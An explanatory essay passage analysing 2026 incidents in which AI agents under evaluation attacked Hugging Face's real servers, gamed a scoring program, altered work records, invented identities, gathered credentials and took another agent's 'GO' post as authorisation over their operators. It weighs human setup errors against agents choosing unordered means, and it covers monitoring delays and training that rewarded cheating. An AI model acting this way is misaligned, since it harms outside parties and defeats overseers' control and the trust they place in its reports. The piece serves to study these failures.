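METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to reject a flag obtained by cheating. An early report by Fortune (2026) had said that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data and did not know they were hacking. Many joined the attack although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI confirms that its version of the scoring program never made the check they were trying to defeat, so the effort gained them nothing.

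One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline on a shared board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Only OpenAI's staff could have authorised the attack, so the agent had in effect accepted a new operator. Other agents read the board and refused to join, calling the attack unethical in their reasoning.

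OpenAI's staff made several errors in preparing and supervising the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that had mistakenly been made impossible. OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for its public products, or the monitoring it used on much of its other work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, one team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet.

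METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the period and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed except where the text says so. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and that most of their deception was aimed at the scoring program.

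### Human error, or means that nobody ordered

One reading of these cases is that people set the limits badly and the machines behaved as expected. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and their filters were disabled. This reading has considerable support. The instructions were false in Anthropic's tests and incomplete in AISI's, and OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks. When OpenAI later reran its test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

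The other reading is that the machines chose methods that nobody had ordered, and that these choices also need explaining. No evaluator had suggested inventing identities or attacking Hugging Face. Agents in the same setup also behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents walked away from an attack that others joined, and most of AISI's runs stayed within bounds. The setup was therefore not the whole cause, since it left more than one course open. The differences don't prove that the agents that held back had better judgement, because chance plays some part in what a model writes.

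An agent's authorised scope includes the limits that a competent person would take for granted. A plumber with the keys to a house has no permission to read the owner's letters, even if the owner forgot to mention them. The fact that AISI never forbade its agents to deceive anyone is therefore a weak defence of the first reading. In several runs, the agents stated the limit in their reasoning before they crossed it. The clearest cases are Opus 4.7 and the agents who joined the attack on Hugging Face. Human error explains far more where the agent had good grounds for thinking that its target was part of a simulation, as in much of Anthropic's testing.

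The two readings are therefore compatible, since both causes can be needed to produce the behavior, but they lead to different repairs. If the limits were the whole problem, tighter network restrictions and clearer instructions would be enough. OpenAI is making such changes, but it is also changing how it trains models. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and contact other agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model most involved. Training then rewarded some of this cheating. The model may have learned the goal of getting a passing score by whatever means worked, much as a coding agent can learn to make tests pass without fixing the code.

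Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect something like this, since resources help with almost any goal. The evidence doesn't show agents resisting correction, the most dangerous of the five meanings of autonomy. AISI ended every run within an hour of raising the alarm. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their work, but mainly to get past a scoring program. An agent that would fool a scorer might one day have a reason to fool a supervisor, and these cases are a poor test of that because hardly anyone tried to stop the agents while they were working.

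In Dennett's terms, the evaluators caused what happened but didn't control it, because they didn't get feedback in time to use it. AISI noticed after three days, OpenAI eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and Anthropic when it reviewed its records about three months after the first incident. Unlike the engineers of a Mars lander, the evaluators faced no signal delay. They remain answerable for what they delegated because they could have watched but didn't. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

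The incidents are also relevant to ISO/IEC's strict definition of autonomy, which requires that a system can modify its goal or its intended domain of use. OpenAI intended its agents to work on practice software inside a sealed environment, but they moved their work to another company's servers. They arguably qualify as autonomous because they changed their domain of use, even though their goal was still to pass the test.

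It is still unclear how much of this came from training and how much from the circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the worst ones to find out which "motives" drove an agent and how they arose. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence but may leave out what caused its behavior. A more direct method would be to rerun the same task many times, changing one thing at a time, such as whether the task can be solved, whether the instructions mention real people, or which training the model has had. OpenAI's comparison with its ChatGPT setup was a start, although it changed both the instructions and the surrounding software at once.
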